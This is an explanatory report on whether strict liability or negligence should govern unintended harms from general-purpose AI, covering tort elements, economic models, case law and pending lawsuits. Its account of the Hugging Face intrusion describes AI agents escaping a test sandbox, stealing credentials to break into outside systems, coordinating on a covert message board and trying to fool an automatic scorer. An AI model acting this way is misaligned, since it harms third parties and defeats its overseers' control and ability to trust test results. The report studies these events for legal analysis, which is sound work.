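# Strict liability or negligence for unintended harms from general-purpose AI models

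## The two rules and the harms in question

Tort law is the part of private law that lets a person who has suffered a harm sue whoever is responsible for it. The person suing is the claimant (the plaintiff, in the United States), and the person or company being sued is the defendant. A claimant who wins usually gets damages, a sum of money meant to put them back where they would have been without the harm. Sometimes the court also grants an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Most tort cases arise from accidents such as car crashes, surgical mistakes and falling masonry.

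Courts handle accidents under two rules. Under negligence, the defendant pays only for harm that resulted from a failure to take reasonable care; civil-law countries such as Germany call this fault liability. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. Negligence is the ordinary rule in the United States and England. Strict liability applies to certain exceptions, including wild animals, blasting with explosives and, with qualifications that are important for software, defective products. AI models do not fit neatly into any of these exceptions, though lawyers have argued for several. So it is an open question which rule should apply when a model like the one behind ChatGPT causes an injury nobody intended.

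### What a claimant must show

A negligence claimant has to establish five things, normally to the standard of "more likely than not". Take a patient who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, gets a figure ten times too high, follows it and ends up in hospital. To win against the company that trained the model, the patient must show:

- Duty: the company had a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward people in the patient's position. Courts find one readily when conduct threatens physical injury, and much less readily when only money is at stake.
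- Breach: the company fell short of the care that a reasonable company in its place would have taken, say by releasing the model without ever checking its answers about drug doses. The standard is objective, so doing one's honest best is no excuse if one's best was poor.
- Causation: without the breach, the injury would not have happened. Showing that the chatbot's answer led to the overdose does not suffice. If a proper check would have missed this particular error, the missing check made no difference and the claim fails.
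- Scope: the injury is of the kind that made the conduct careless to begin with. An overdose qualifies. If a bus hits the patient on the way to the pharmacy, the wrong answer is among the causes of that injury too, but no court would charge the developer with it.
- Damage: the patient suffered a harm of a sort that courts compensate. Someone who notices the extra zero and takes the right dose has no claim, however careless the company was.

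American lawyers often count four elements, because they fold scope into causation under the name "proximate cause".

Under strict liability, the patient no longer has to prove breach, which means finding out how the company trained and tested the model and persuading a court that a reasonable company would have done it differently. Causation is also easier to prove, because the patient only has to link the model to the injury, without showing that a proper check would have caught the error. Duty is mostly no longer a separate issue, since each strict rule already specifies whose harm it covers. The other requirements remain, so a patient who cannot show that the overdose, rather than the underlying illness, put them in the hospital loses under either rule.

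Strict liability also has limits. Most versions let the defendant raise the claimant's own carelessness as a defense, and each applies only under certain conditions, such as when a product is defective or an activity is unusually dangerous. A developer under strict liability would therefore not be liable for every harm that follows the use of its chatbot.

### The parties, and three cases

A general-purpose model, often called a "foundation model" in American legal writing, can be used for many tasks that its developer did not individually choose, such as drafting a lease or looking for bugs in payroll software. The maker of a program that reads mammograms, by contrast, knows what the program is for and can test it for that use.

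The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into a service or runs it for others, as a pharmacy chain does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The user gives it tasks. One company can hold several of these roles, and a developer that tests a new model in-house holds all three. A third party is a victim who has no contract with the developer or the deployer. The contract matters because a user has accepted terms of service, which may limit what the user can claim, and could have chosen another product or none, whereas a third party accepted no terms and often did not know the model existed.

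Three cases recur throughout.

In the dosing case, a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine, and the user is physically injured.

In the break-in case, an agent breaks into a third party's computers while working on a legitimate task that someone assigned to it. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. The assigned task did not include the break-in.

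This report covers unintended harm, meaning harm that no developer, deployer or user meant to cause. It excludes misuse, where a user deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example to write malicious software and extort money from a hospital with it. Misuse is relevant here only where a liability rule also covers it. A statute that made developers pay for all harm "caused by" their models, with no further conditions, would probably cover it.

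The definition refers to the intentions of people and companies, not to anything that happens inside a model, because people and companies are the ones a court can order to pay. It includes many harms caused by blameworthy conduct, since a company that ignores an obvious danger, even recklessly, has not intended the result. However, tort law generally treats someone who was substantially certain that a harm would follow as having intended it, so those harms fall outside the definition.

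### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in case happened on a large scale in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a software weakness and must produce a working attack on it, inside an isolated environment without direct internet access. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without the filters that keep its commercial models away from dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum capability.

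A longer technical report from OpenAI followed on 26 August. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, and a research prototype model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release. The prototype did most of the damage. Agents got out of the isolated environment on 8 July. Over the following days they gathered login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet and used them, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to gain deeper access. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data. They went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also entered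 one account on each of four other companies' services.

The best independent figures on scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reports that the log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events.

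Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's security staff did not connect the two events until 20 July, after an alarm about odd activity on OpenAI's own network; credentials the agents had taken matched ones that Hugging Face had already found stolen.

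OpenAI says the agents' actions were "unintended", a by-product of attempts to solve the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. When agents could not solve tasks honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they went to Hugging Face to look for the solutions, while METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR also found agents whose written reasoning acknowledged that the attack lay outside their assigned task. These details matter little for liability, because on neither account did a human mean the break-in to happen. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as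 strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Its technical report lists several early warnings. On 8 May an agent given an impossible task in training tried and failed to get around its restrictions. By 26 May other agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of its internal software. It took that software offline, made some fixes, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again a day later.

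A claimant would emphasize those two days in July, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In OpenAI's defense, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software, the people in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant, and OpenAI describes the episode as an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI reports that the models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when it reran the test with the instructions and software that customers get. That result could also help the claimant, because it shows that an easy precaution existed, though one that would have interfered with measuring the models' full abilities.

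METR's work does not settle the matter. Its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and the episodes during training, so the account of the May warnings comes from OpenAI alone. METR also acknowledged that it had relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read transcripts too long for people to get through.

Hugging Face is an imperfect example of a third party because OpenAI was its customer. But the intrusion was unrelated to that relationship, and the owners of the accounts on the four other services may have had no dealings with OpenAI at all. The element of damage is also a difficulty, because much of what Hugging Face lost was presumably staff time and cleanup costs. Courts may class these as pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to person or property, for which tort law often gives no remedy.

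### The lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but, as of early October, had not sued. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve evidence and halt the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories and mentions possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy law. Two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court followed.

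Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the earlier suit on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a detailed summary on a website that tracks AI incidents, sets out the legal theory. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, which forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission" or causing such access. It sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful or unfair business practices if they have been injured themselves. LASST claims it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. It also invokes a new California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

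LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", after disabling the safeguards and giving agents tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

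California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation in which Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the complaint is based on public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort, and again on the Unfair Competition Law, this time for misleading statements about testing. The state seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation.

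The state claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If that holds up, it will be difficult to describe the July intrusion as unforeseeable. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That defence is weaker than it may sound, because although common practice in an industry is evidence of what reasonable care requires, courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In a newsletter a few days later, Bonta accused the company of having "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

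A court could decide both suits without choosing between negligence and strict liability. LASST relies on a computer crime statute that requires knowing access, which is more culpable than carelessness. A win on that ground would not settle what a developer owes when it did not know, whether or not it was careless. California's references to red flags and missing safeguards do sound like negligence, but a nuisance claim depends on whether the interference with the public was unreasonable, and the unfair competition claim depends on whether OpenAI misled people. No one in either suit asks OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face.

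A suit that Florida filed on 1 June 2026, before the intrusion, comes closer in form. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida pleads both negligence and strict liability, among other claims, and does seek damages. But the suit concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product.

### Two yardsticks for comparing the rules

With so little case law to go on, most of the argument over which rule is better runs on economics. The usual yardstick goes back to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970): a good liability rule keeps the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them as low as possible. Write *x* for what a developer spends on precautions, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident given that spending, and *H* for the size of the harm. The expected harm is *p(x)* × *H*, and the quantity to minimise is

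*x* + *p(x)* × *H*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a hacking test carries a 5 percent chance of a break-in that would cost outsiders $100 million. With no precautions, the total cost of precautions and expected harm is $5 million. Closer monitoring for $1 million would cut the chance to 2 percent and the total to $3 million. A second layer of isolation, for a further $1.5 million, would cut the chance to 1 percent but raise the total to $3.5 million. By this measure, the developer should pay for the monitoring but not the extra isolation.

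The sum says how carefully to run the test. It does not say whether to run it at all, and for that the benefits have to come in. If the test is worth $10 million to everyone it affects, counting outsiders who gain from safer models as well as the developer, then it is worth running at a cost of $3 million. If it is worth $2 million, the best course is to drop it. Damages do not appear anywhere in the calculation. A payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face makes one richer and the other poorer by the same amount, and it matters to the total only through its effect on what developers do beforehand. (Lawyers' fees and court time are a real cost, and a full accounting adds them.)

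That criterion ignores who ends up paying, which is the main reason to keep a second one, fairness between injurer and victim. The best short argument that fairness favors strict liability is in legal scholar George Fletcher's 1972 article "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory". Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so neither has a complaint unless the other drives badly. A pilot whose plane falls on a farmhouse has exposed the farmer to a risk that the farmer never imposed in return. Fletcher held that people owe compensation for harm from such one-sided risks, however careful they were. OpenAI's test fits this pattern because OpenAI chose to run it and stood to learn from it, while Hugging Face was not exposing OpenAI to any comparable risk.

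Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the classic case for negligence in *The Common Law* (1881). If a company took all reasonable care and an accident happened anyway, it has done no wrong. Making it pay shifts a misfortune from one blameless party to another, and Holmes thought the state needed a better reason to do that than the fact that the defendant's act was one of the causes. Otherwise, he wrote, the state might as well insure everyone against accidents and spread the cost among all citizens.

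Holmes's argument seems stronger in the dosing case, where the patient sought out the chatbot and benefits whenever it is right. Fletcher's seems stronger in the break-in case, at least for now. His argument depends on one side imposing most of the risk on the other. If most companies come to run agents that occasionally stray into one another's systems, they will impose risks on each other much as drivers do, and a victim with its own agents would have a weaker claim in fairness to compensation from a careful developer.

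## Care: what precautions each rule induces

The sum *x* + *p(x)* × *H* counts costs to everyone. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety considers its own costs, which are its precautions plus the damages it expects to pay. Its level of care is the amount of precaution it takes each time it trains, releases or runs a model. By the economic standard, a liability rule induces the right level of care if the same level minimizes both sums. The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that strict liability and negligence can both meet this standard. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives what is now the standard version of the argument.

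### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to deploy an agent that could cause $1,000 million of harm to outsiders. The developer can take no precautions, basic care or full care. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Care level | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
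| None | 0 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Basic | 10 | 2% | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Full | 18 | 1% | 10 | 28 | 28 | 18 |

Under strict liability the developer pays for its precautions and for any accident, so its costs are the same as society's. It therefore chooses full care, at $28 million.

Under negligence, suppose the court sets due care (the care level that avoids liability) at full care. A developer that takes full care spends $18 million on precautions and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. If it takes only basic care, it saves $8 million but faces $20 million in expected damages, so it chooses full care here too. Full care still leaves $10 million of expected harm, which victims bear instead of the developer.

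On these assumptions, the choice of rule does not affect how likely the accident is, only who pays for the accidents that full care fails to prevent. But the assumptions are demanding. The developer must be able to pay $1,000 million, victims must be able to prove their case, and the court must know that full care is the right standard and be able to tell whether the developer met it. If all of that held, every developer would take due care and no court would ever find one careless, yet real courts often find companies careless.

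The two rules also differ in whose information determines the level of care. Suppose full care costs $21 million, and only the developer knows this. Full care now costs society $31 million in total and basic care $30 million, so basic care is slightly better. A strictly liable developer would switch to basic care. Under negligence, if the court still required full care, the developer would spend the $21 million, because basic care would cost it $30 million. Strict liability lets the developer, who knows most about the costs, weigh them, and the court only has to measure the harm.

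Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, doubts that this advantage matters much here. Choi argues that strict liability is just a penalty if developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. That is right about precautions nobody has invented yet, but a developer facing $10 million or $20 million of expected damages per deployment has more reason to fund the research that would find them than a developer that only has to match known good practice.

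### The Hand formula

American lawyers usually trace the cost-benefit test for negligence to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew readjusted the mooring lines on a row of barges in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. With nobody on board to notice the leak, the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

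Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it did (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand put no figures on any of the three. He pointed to the short January days and the busy wartime harbor, and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

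The formula matches the economic model only if a court applies it to each increase in care separately. In the example, going from basic to full care costs $8 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is careless. A further layer of isolation would cost another $4 million and cut the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, preventing only $2 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is reasonable. A court that looked at the whole package would see $22 million of precautions preventing $42 million of expected harm, and would wrongly require the extra layer.

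For frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), the hardest number to find is *P*, the probability of harm. Harbors have long records of barges breaking loose, but no comparable record exists for AI agents that break into other companies' systems. A developer's own log of near misses, such as the losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, would be a starting point.

### Standards that are too low, too narrow or too high

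If a court wrongly accepts basic care as adequate, a developer under negligence spends only $10 million on care. The total cost to society rises only from $28 million to $30 million, but the expected harm to victims doubles from $10 million to $20 million. A strictly liable developer would take full care whatever standard the court set.

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil predicts that courts will check whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system given how little anyone knows about controlling it. He compares this to how courts treat an SUV hitting a pedestrian. They consider whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil favors strict liability, so he has a reason to emphasise the weakness of negligence.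 But Choi, who favors negligence, describes the doctrine similarly: a reasonable developer must know the commonly used techniques, but need not adopt cutting-edge research not yet established in practice.

More generally, Shavell points out that a court cannot include in due care any precaution it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Negligence gives no incentive to take such precautions, while strict liability does. At an AI company, these might include how seriously staff take a strange result, or how much time senior researchers spend on safety before a release. Weil lists changes to a system's architecture and more research into how models work among the precautions that a developer is best placed to choose.

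Courts can examine some important decisions. OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests on 7 July, for example, is documented, and a jury can judge it without knowing much about machine learning. Negligence probably works tolerably well for operational decisions like that one, and much less well for choices made years earlier about what sort of model to train.

Courts can also demand too much. If a court requires the extra layer of isolation, the developer will add it, because meeting that standard costs $22 million and full care plus liability would cost $28 million. The total cost to society is then $30 million, again $2 million more than necessary. If meeting the standard cost more than $28 million, the developer would ignore it, take full care and pay for accidents, just as it would under strict liability.

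### Uncertain standards

The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows what precautions a court would require. In reality, developers can only guess what counts as "reasonable care" for an AI agent until a court has ruled. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that this kind of uncertainty has two opposing effects on a company's incentive to take care. A careless company may escape liability, which weakens the incentive. But each additional precaution also improves the company's chance of paying nothing, which strengthens the incentive and sometimes leads to excessive precautions.

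Either effect can dominate in the example. Suppose the developer thinks a court is as likely as not to find full care negligent after an accident, but would certainly accept full care with the extra layer. Full care then costs the developer $18 million plus $5 million in expected damages (half of $10 million), or $23 million in total. Full care with the extra layer costs $22 million, so the developer takes too much care. Suppose instead that a court would certainly accept full care and has a 30% chance of finding basic care negligent. Basic care then costs $10 million plus $6 million in expected damages, which is less than the $18 million for full care, so the developer takes too little care.

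The developer's choice of care also depends heavily on how courts handle causation. In the table, a careless developer pays for every accident, even one that proper care would not have prevented. Half of the 2 percent of deployments that go wrong with basic care would also have gone wrong with full care. If courts can identify those accidents and reject the claims, the expected damages from stopping at basic care fall from $20 million to $10 million. The developer's total cost is then $20 million, only slightly more than the $18 million for full care. If it also had a 30 percent chance of defeating the remaining claims in court, its total would fall to $17 million, and it would stop at basic care.

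Calfee and Craswell prove that when careless defendants pay only for the extra harm their carelessness caused, uncertainty can lead to too little care but never to too much. They add that courts sometimes make careless defendants pay for all the accidents, particularly when better care would only have made accidents less likely. It is unclear which approach courts would take to AI. Often no one can tell whether another round of testing would have caught a particular failure, so whoever has to prove this will usually lose on that question.

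Uncertainty about momentary lapses also leads companies to take more care than the law requires. Shavell's example is a driver who sneezes and swerves. Similarly, on-call staff at a careful company can misread an alarm, and a court will see that mistake more clearly than the company's years of good habits. If courts then use common practice as a guide to what is reasonable, the extra care becomes the new minimum, and the next cautious company adds a further margin.

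Strict liability avoids these problems because the developer pays no matter how careful it was. In its pure form, it gives the developer no reason to take precautions that would only help it look good in court.

### When victims and users can take care too

In *Carroll Towing*, Hand used his formula to decide whether the victim, a barge owner suing for the loss of its barge, had taken enough care of its own property. The court found that it had not. It let the owner recover in full for the collision but only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented.

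Strict liability without any such reduction can make victims careless. Suppose that, once the developer has taken full care, the outsiders in the example could spend $1 million on better security to reduce the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. That would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so they should do it. Under negligence they will, because they bear the losses that remain when the developer has been careful. Under strict liability they are fully compensated whether or not they improve their security, so they have no financial reason to spend the money.

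The usual solution is a defense of contributory negligence, under which a victim who failed to take due care loses the claim. Most American states now reduce the award in proportion to fault instead. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, considers strict liability with the full defense. If the court sets the victim's due care correctly, victims spend the $1 million to protect their claims, and the developer still takes full care because it knows it will have to pay. But the court must again decide what reasonable care is, this time for the victim, so strict liability loses part of its advantage in simplicity.

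This may matter less for break-ins than it does in the model. A company like Hugging Face already has to protect itself against criminals who will never pay compensation, so the chance of recovering money from an AI developer is unlikely to change its security budget much. The defense could still reduce what Hugging Face recovers if a court decided that the weaknesses OpenAI's agents found in its systems were signs of carelessness rather than normal flaws.

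In the dosing case, the patient has a strong reason to be careful regardless of the liability rule, because compensation does not undo an overdose. The patient can also check the packet. Whether failing to check is careless should depend on how the developer presented the chatbot. If it was sold as a source of medical advice, it is hard to blame the patient for relying on it.

A defense based on the victim's fault does not help the developer when a careless user injures someone else. If a user gives an agent far more access than its task requires and the agent damages a stranger's systems, the stranger has done nothing wrong. The stranger may also be able to sue the user in negligence, and the developer may be able to recover from the user part of what it paid, but many users would have too little money for this to matter much.

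Market pressure might protect some users without liability. Shavell uses restaurants to explain when this would work. If diners could see which kitchens were clean, dirty restaurants would lose customers and clean up without any lawsuits. If diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, a restaurant that pays for better hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so no restaurant pays for it. Chatbot users are mostly like the second group of diners, because they cannot see how thoroughly a developer tested its chatbot's answers about drug doses. Third parties buy nothing, so they exert no market pressure.

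### Who sets the standard

Under a negligence rule, a jury would by default decide what due care requires of frontier developers, using the standard of a reasonable developer. In considering how much weight to give industry custom, Hand cited an 1843 decision against a schooner's owners who had left it with no one aboard in Provincetown Harbor, even though this was the custom there. He also left open the possibility that custom should determine whether a barge needed an attendant at night.

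Choi suggests that the rule for doctors and lawyers might suit AI developers better than a reasonableness standard. Courts judge these professionals by the customs of their profession, and where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school meets the standard. Choi argues that a reasonableness standard needs some agreement about what is reasonable, and decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have produced none. A customary standard would allow different approaches but still rule out practices that everyone regards as unacceptable. AI experts would still have to testify about what the custom is.

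Only a few companies build frontier models, so they would set the custom. If they all took only basic care, that would be the standard, and victims would bear the extra $10 million in the example each time. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major lab has the same problem, would then be a good defense. Medicine has far more practitioners, and most of them gain little from a low standard in someone else's specialty.

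A legislature could also set the standard of care. Breaking a safety statute can count as carelessness in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se, while complying with one is usually good, though not conclusive, evidence of care. A statute helps only if it is specific. Choi gives the example of California's 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Apart from requiring written safety protocols, the bill would have given courts little guidance beyond the ordinary negligence standard. Choi is not much more hopeful about the voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, which lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the thresholds to human judgment.

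Dean Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government authorise and oversee several competing private certifiers. A developer could choose to join one, and the certifier would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models.

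That protection would not cover most of the harms discussed here. Ball accepts that if a model got out of its test environment and started defrauding people, its developer could and probably should be liable. Ball published this more than a year before OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. Certification could still matter for unintended harm as evidence of due care, or if a legislature extended the protection further than Ball proposes.

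Developers might accept a fairly demanding certificate. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised companies will sometimes take a less favorable rule if it is clear. In the example, the developer that expected to pay $23 million under a vague standard would prefer a certificate that cost $22 million and removed the uncertainty. But competition between certifiers could lower the standard of care. A certifier that required only basic care would save its clients $8 million compared with one that required full care, and would presumably attract more of them. Ball says the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Whether they worked would depend heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw a lax certifier's authorisation, and to do that the government would need to know what care was adequate.

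### Evidence from workers' compensation

The claim that both rules produce the same care is hard to test because legislatures have seldom replaced negligence with a no-fault rule across a whole field. The best example is workplace accidents in the United States. Before 1911, injured workers generally had to prove that their employer was negligent, and they lost if their own carelessness had contributed. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) estimates that the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings under the old system, while most states' payments under the new one were worth between about two and eight years' earnings.

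Price Fishback studied deaths in coal mines in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930. Because states changed their liability rules at different times, he could compare death rates with and without the new laws while controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, the use of cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. Death rates were 28 percent higher under workers' compensation and 20 percent higher under laws that kept negligence but made it easier for workers to sue.

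Better reporting of deaths may explain part of the increase, as Fishback and Kantor acknowledge, but their main explanation is that miners took more risks. Mines paid them by the ton, so a miner could earn more by filling a car before propping up the roof. A miner hurt in a roof fall would probably have received little or nothing under negligence, because the employer could blame him, but he was sure to be paid under workers' compensation. Employers could have prevented the extra accidents only by sending supervisors constantly around remote parts of the mine, which would have cost more than paying the claims.

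This is what the model predicts for a no-fault rule with no defense of contributory negligence, when the victim can prevent the accident more cheaply than the injurer. The results were the opposite where employers had more control, as on factory floors, which supervisors could watch much more easily than a coal face. James Chelius studied deaths from machinery, most of them in workplaces, in 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that workers' compensation reduced them. A later reanalysis also found a reduction, but in some versions it was too small to distinguish from zero.

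A third party whose computers an AI agent breaks into is more like the factory worker, since the developer controls most of what determines whether the harm occurs. A chatbot user falls in between. Both comparisons are loose, because workers' compensation paid at most about two-thirds of lost wages and applied to people who had a contract with the injurer.

Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, were more favorable to the modern system. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths by occupation to examine how death rates varied with the level of benefits. Their estimates imply that workplace deaths would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. This figure is extrapolated from differences in benefits within an existing system, so it is weaker evidence about a change of rule than Fishback's before-and-after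 comparison. However, it covers many kinds of work, while Fishback studied only one, which had an unusual division of control.

Insurance pricing may also explain some of the difference between studies. An insured employer pays for accidents mainly through its premiums. Kniesner and Leeth (2000) explain in *Workplace Safety Policy* that higher benefits give employers a reason to improve safety only to the extent that insurers adjust premiums to each firm's accident record. In the United States, insurers did this fully only for the largest workplaces, and the smallest firms paid the same premium however many of their workers got hurt.

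## Proof: who can show what went wrong

The economic model of care assumes that the court knows what a developer did and what it should have done. In a real negligence lawsuit, the injured person has to prove both. Critics argue that this makes negligence far weaker in practice than on paper, because developers hold most of the evidence about how they trained, tested and monitored their models. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called this the proof-of-breach problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers and thinks courts can solve the problem without abandoning that rule.

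Law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms of good practice are still emerging.

### The dosing case, step by step

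The patient who took ten times the right dose starts with a chat transcript that shows what the chatbot answered but not why. To prove negligence, the patient must first identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. The developer may have never tested the model on dosing questions, tested it and ignored the results, or failed to have software check every dose against a drug database, but the patient cannot tell which. Asking the same question again may not help, because a model's answers vary between attempts and the developer may have replaced the model since.

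A patient who settles on the drug database must then show that a reasonable developer would have used it. Suppose the check costs $3 million a year and catches 80 percent of dangerous answers. Users ask 50 million dosing questions a year, and one dangerous answer in 25 puts somebody in the hospital, at a cost of $50,000. If the chatbot gets one question in 20,000 dangerously wrong, it causes 100 injuries and $5 million of harm a year. The check would prevent $4 million of that, so leaving it out was careless. If the error rate is one in 100,000, the check would prevent only $800,000 of harm, and leaving it out was reasonable. The patient's case depends on an error rate that the developer is much better placed to know.

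The patient must also show that the precaution would have prevented this particular injury. That is easy with the database, which would probably have caught the error, but harder if the missing precaution was more testing. Suppose another month of tests would have led the developer to fix a third of the errors that hurt people. Each patient would more likely than not have been injured anyway, so every claim would fail, even though the missing tests caused a third of the injuries. Weil uses this difficulty as an argument for strict liability.

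If a pharmacy chain deployed the chatbot with its own instructions, the patient also has to separate the chain's mistakes from the developer's. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts draw a causal graph of what each company, user and AI system contributed. Such a graph might organize the evidence, but someone would still have to provide it.

### What a lawsuit can bring out

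American courts already let claimants get evidence from inside a company through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. At the outset, a claimant needs only enough of the story to persuade a judge not to dismiss the suit.

The first chatbot suits suggest that people with grave injuries can get that far. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to do so. The family also accuses OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a similar suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which later agreed to settle. Ramakrishnan takes that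 refusal as early evidence that claimants will usually find proof of carelessness when a model has behaved outrageously.

Courts also do not need to work out what happened inside the model. They judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they decide without neuroscientific evidence whether an employer supervised its staff properly. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can treat AI developers the same way.

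The cost of litigation is harder to overcome. A family suing over a death may win enough to pay for years of litigation, but a patient with a $50,000 hospital bill cannot pay experts to review a developer's test records, and few lawyers would take the case for a share of the damages. Suitable experts may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers of frontier models used to work for the leading developers, may still hold shares in them, and depend on them for access to new models.

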